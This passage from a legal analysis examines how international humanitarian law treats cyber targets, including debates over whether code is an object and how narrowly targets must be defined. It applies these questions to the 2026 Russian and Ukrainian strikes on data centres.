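Schmitt expected the law to move from the Tallinn majority's position. In a 2014 article that Mačák cites, he stressed how far governments depend on digital records for the census, social benefits, voting and taxation. He accepted that law must respond to its context to remain effective, but thought that states would have to make the change. Ten years later, in the Lieber Institute post, he wrote that the gap between the two camps had widened. By then he saw little hope that states would resolve either question in the foreseeable future.

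Schmitt therefore proposed two policies that states could adopt voluntarily without settling the law. Under the first, a state would refrain from cyber operations that would interfere with "essential civilian functions or services" by targeting civilian infrastructure or data. The policy protects the function, so it would not matter whether the attacker disabled a server, deleted a program or erased a database. Schmitt's examples include social services for poor, elderly and disabled people, schools, and the integrity of banks' data. States would have to agree on a list of essential functions and services, or each write its own.

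The second policy is modelled on the rule of proportionality. A state would refrain from an operation if the expected concrete harm to civilians was excessive in relation to the concrete benefit it expected in the conflict. The state would have to count more kinds of harm than under the legal rule, including a temporary disruption that kept people from their bank accounts, even though it damaged nothing and was not an attack. But the state could also count any concrete benefit related to the conflict, not just a direct military advantage.

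The two policies would protect the land registry better than the majority's reading of the law does, at least if a state listed property records as essential. They might do less for the tax database, because Schmitt excluded from the first policy any function that contributes even indirectly to the enemy's military strength or staying power, and taxes pay for the war. An attacker who deleted tax records to cut that funding could claim the exclusion. Only the second policy would then require the attacker to weigh the harm to civilians.

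## How narrowly a cyber target must be defined

If code can be a target, an attacker can aim at something much smaller than a computer. In the same 2015 article, Harrison Dinniss argued that attackers should often do so, because the size of the target affects how much civilian harm they have to weigh.

### Civilian functions inside a military objective

In the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), the West Point law professors Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu explain that a dual-use object that meets the test for a military objective is no longer civilian, even if civilians still use it. Suppose a telephone exchange serves both an army headquarters and the surrounding town. The exchange is a military objective, so an attacker weighing proportionality does not count the town's loss of it as damage to a civilian object.

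Some of the harm to the town still counts. If people die because nobody can call an ambulance, the attacker has to weigh the deaths it should have expected, along with any damage to neighbouring buildings. Some lawyers would also count the loss of the civilian use itself. The problem Harrison Dinniss addressed arises on the stricter view, which excludes that loss. A wider target then includes more civilian functions, so the attacker has less harm to weigh.

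### The network, the switch and the code

Harrison Dinniss uses the example of a network switch (a device that passes data between computers) that carries a piece of military code. An attacker could define the target as the whole network, the switch or the code.

To illustrate the difference, suppose the network has 50 switches, each with civilian equipment and software worth $100,000, and only one also carries the military code. The attacker could disable the whole network, wreck that switch, or delete the code. The table shows how much civilian loss the attacker would have to count in each case.

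| Target as defined | Whole network disabled | Only the one switch wrecked | Only the code deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| The switch | $4.9 million | $0 | $0 |
| The code | $5 million | $100,000 | $0 |

These figures assume that civilian software counts as an object. They leave out injuries and damage elsewhere, which count under every definition.

Disabling the whole network destroys $5 million of civilian property however the attacker defines the target, but an attacker who defines the target as the network counts none of that loss as collateral damage. Wrecking the one switch destroys $100,000 of civilian property, and the attacker counts that loss only if the target is defined as the code.

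### From distinction to precautions

Harrison Dinniss did not think that the principle of distinction, the duty to direct attacks only at military objectives, itself requires the narrowest definition. An attacker who wrecks the switch has attacked a military objective, which is all the principle demands. She relied instead on three more specific rules in Additional Protocol I:

- Article 57(2) contains the duty to choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm, as far as feasible.
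- Article 57(3) applies when an attacker can choose between several military objectives to gain a similar military advantage. The attacker must choose the one that is likely to put civilians and civilian objects in the least danger.
- Article 51(5)(a) prohibits a bombardment that treats clearly separated and distinct military objectives in a town, or in a similar concentration of civilians, as a single objective.

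Harrison Dinniss argued that these rules push an attacker towards the narrower target when there is a choice and the military advantage is similar. An attacker with a missile but no network access cannot choose to delete the code. The advantage may also differ greatly, since the enemy might reinstall deleted code from a copy within an hour but need weeks to replace a burnt switch.

Article 57(3) seems to support her best, because it describes almost exactly this choice. Article 51(5)(a) is a weaker basis for singling out code on one switch, because its drafters were concerned with the bombing of whole areas and it applies only where there are several military objectives. It is more useful against an attacker who treats a whole network as the target because a few scattered machines do military work. The Tallinn Manual adapts the rule to cyber operations in this way. According to its commentary,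 an attacker may not shut down the cooling in a mostly civilian server farm, overheating every server, if it could disable the farm's military servers alone.

Harrison Dinniss compared the network to a railway. Military trains may make a particular bridge or junction a lawful target without making every line in the country a target. The Red Cross commentary on Article 57(3) also uses railways as an example, noting that in the Second World War some attackers cut lines at crucial points away from inhabited areas instead of bombing stations, which are usually in towns.

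One objection is that commanders cannot be so precise, especially when they have little time. Her argument allows for this, because it requires a narrower attack only where one is feasible. Cyber operations also tend to need detailed knowledge of the target. Stuxnet, for instance, did damage only where industrial controllers were set up in a particular way. The objection still has some force, because a planner may know exactly where the military code is but little about the civilian programs that share the switch.

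### Why the code has to be an object

This argument depends in two ways on code being an object. Article 57(3) applies when there is a choice between military objectives, so an attacker can be obliged to choose the code over the switch only if the code is itself a military objective. And if code is not an object, the smallest target available is the switch, or perhaps a physical part of it.

The civilian programs on the switch must also count as objects. Otherwise, an attacker who wiped the whole switch would damage no civilian object, because the hardware is a military objective.

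Someone who accepts the Tallinn majority's view might try to reach the same result through Article 57(2), by treating deletion as a less destructive way to attack the switch. This works only if losing the switch would foreseeably injure people or damage other property, because otherwise Article 57(2) gives the attacker no reason to prefer the less destructive method.

Harrison Dinniss's distinction between code and content limits the protection her approach provides. If the switch also stores a civilian database, the attacker would have to count the loss of the program that runs the database but generally not the loss of the records in it.

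### Schmitt's reply on host systems

In his 2015 reply, Schmitt argued that a system that stores military code is itself a military objective. Even if the code is an object, the attacker may target the system that hosts it and does not have to count the loss of that system's civilian functions. Lawyers similarly treat a warehouse where an army keeps shells as a military objective, not just the shells. Under Schmitt's view, an attacker who wrecks the switch in the invented example would not count the $100,000 of civilian property on it.

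Schmitt accepted, as an exception, that harm to the civilian components counts if the attacker could have attacked the military components separately. This answers much of Harrison Dinniss's point about networks. In the invented example, the attacker could have hit only the one switch that has military code, so an attacker who disables all 50 has to count the damage to the other 49.

It is less clear whether the exception helps with the single switch. If software can be a component that someone attacks separately, Schmitt and Harrison Dinniss would agree about most cases, whether or not they call the software an object. But the Tallinn majority did not regard code as something one can attack separately. If the exception covers only hardware, an attacker who could delete the code may instead wreck the switch without counting the loss of its civilian functions.

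The comparison with a warehouse is weakest in that situation. A bomb can hardly destroy the shells without damaging the warehouse, whereas a cyber operation may be able to delete the code while leaving everything else running. Her argument is therefore most persuasive when the attacker already has access to the system and the enemy cannot easily restore the code.

### Location in a network

Harrison Dinniss also proposed that a node, meaning a device connected to a network, could be a military objective because of its location in the network. A node's position in a network can be like that of a mountain pass on the ground, wherever the device physically is. Examples would be a router that all traffic to a command centre has to cross, or a server that is the only way into a closed military system. Article 52(2) refers to capture as well as destruction, so it could also cover taking control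 of such a node in order to use it.

She conceded that these nodes would usually qualify by use or purpose anyway. A router that carries command traffic is in military use, and a backup router that the enemy intends to switch to qualifies by purpose. Location would matter mainly for a node that the enemy neither uses nor plans to use, but whose position makes it valuable to control.

Adding a network's best-connected nodes to the list of lawful targets fits awkwardly with Harrison Dinniss's case for defining targets narrowly, because those nodes often carry a great deal of civilian traffic. Alcala and Nasu use "location" in its physical sense, and think a data centre's buildings are unlikely to qualify as military objectives by location unless they stand somewhere of military significance, such as a military base.

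### The 2026 attacks on data centres

In September and October 2026, Russia and Ukraine struck each other's data centres. The buildings and servers are tangible, so the targeting rules apply to them whether or not data itself counts as an object. The legal difficulty is deciding how far the target extends and how to treat the civilian data and services inside it.

On 25 September a Russian strike damaged a Datagroup data centre in a Kyiv office building. TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026) reported that the attack that day killed at least three people and injured seven. Datagroup said all its services kept running from backup sites, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). A strike the next day shut down a Cosmonova data centre in another office building and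 interrupted several television channels. On 6 October Russia's defence ministry announced strikes on four centres it described as "used in the interests of the Ukrainian armed forces", according to *Russia Hits Data Centers in Major Ukrainian Cities* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

Ukraine struck a data centre of the Russian internet company Yandex in Sasovo on 8 October. Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex* reported that nobody was hurt, but the centre shut down completely for a time, disrupting Yandex and other companies that used it. *Data centre warfare* (2026), by DIESL, a research group at Aalto University and Oxford, reported that by 16 October Ukrainian drones had struck three of Yandex's six large data centres and a facility used by Sberbank, a Russian bank. The outages affected taxi apps, digital wallets, airport websites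 and glucose monitors.

Kyiv described its strikes as retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres and telecommunications sites. Retaliation does not make a data centre a military objective. Both states are parties to Additional Protocol I, and Article 52(1) prohibits attacks and reprisals against civilian objects. Each of the four centres therefore has to meet the two-part test for a military objective. Russia's claim of military use addresses the first part, but it would have to be true of each centre.

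In *Data Centers as Military Objectives*, published on 29 October, Milanovic and Schmitt (2026) examined four major legal questions raised by the two sides' attacks and the justifications they gave. The question of scale had already arisen in a dispute over Ukrainian drone strikes, which began in mid-July, on more than twenty warehouses belonging to Wildberries, Russia's largest online retailer. In the Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* (2026), the international lawyer Davit Khachatryan argued that the company was not a proper unit of assessment. Article 52(2) refers to objects, not owners, so evidence about one warehouse justifies an attack only on that warehouse. He allowed that lawyers may sometimes assess the parts of an air defence network together because they share a military function, whereas the Wildberries warehouses share only an owner.

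Khachatryan noted that Schmitt had taken the same view of the rule in *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* (2026). On this view, an attacker must assess the individual target, not a sector, system or network. Schmitt is therefore close to Harrison Dinniss on large targets, although they still disagree about code inside a single machine.

On this reasoning, strikes on three Yandex centres need three separate assessments. The centres are probably more closely connected than warehouses, because a cloud company can move work between them. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes Yandex as thoroughly integrated into Russian life, so their shared function seems largely civilian.

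A single data centre raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Writing in July, before these strikes, Alcala and Nasu argued that a data centre is "not a singular object". They would examine its buildings and support systems, its servers and network equipment, and its data and applications. The building will often qualify as a military objective only because of how the enemy uses, or is expected to use, what is inside. Their method resembles Harrison Dinniss's, but they examine the parts to decide whether the centre qualifies. They do not argue that an attacker must then strike only the military parts.

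A long-range drone can hardly hit just one rack of servers. If an army uses a few racks in a large civilian data centre, Schmitt's exception depends on whether the attacker had another way to disable them, such as a cyber operation. Outsiders will seldom know whether the attacker had that option, or whether it would have given a similar advantage.

Backups also affect the military advantage of a strike. Alcala and Nasu give the example of a server storing military satellite imagery. If copies exist elsewhere, destroying the server may offer no definite military advantage. The strike on Datagroup is not unlawful merely because its services kept running, since the test depends on what the attacker could reasonably expect at the time. But an attacker who knew that military work would also continue from backup sites would find it hard to justify the strike.

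The civilian losses also differ in how they count:

- Injury to a patient whose glucose monitor stops working counts under every definition of the target, if the attacker should have expected it.
- The inconvenience of a failed taxi app probably does not count even under the narrowest definition, because it is not death, injury or damage to an object.
- Burnt civilian servers count if they are separate objects, but not if the whole centre is one military objective.
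- Lost programs count on Harrison Dinniss's view of data, but lost records generally do not.

The defending state also influences how narrowly an attacker can aim. Klonowska and Schmitt point out in *Data Centers at War* (2026) that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine the risks civilians face in war. Article 58 of the Protocol requires states, as far as feasible, to keep civilians and civilian objects away from military objectives. If an army keeps its data in a separate building, an attacker can choose a smaller target and has less excuse for hitting civilian servers. Moving civilian systems elsewhere also helps. According to DIESL, Ukraine moved critical government and banking systems abroad in 2022, while Russia's digital sovereignty policies and Western sanctions have concentrated its critical systems in data centres at home.
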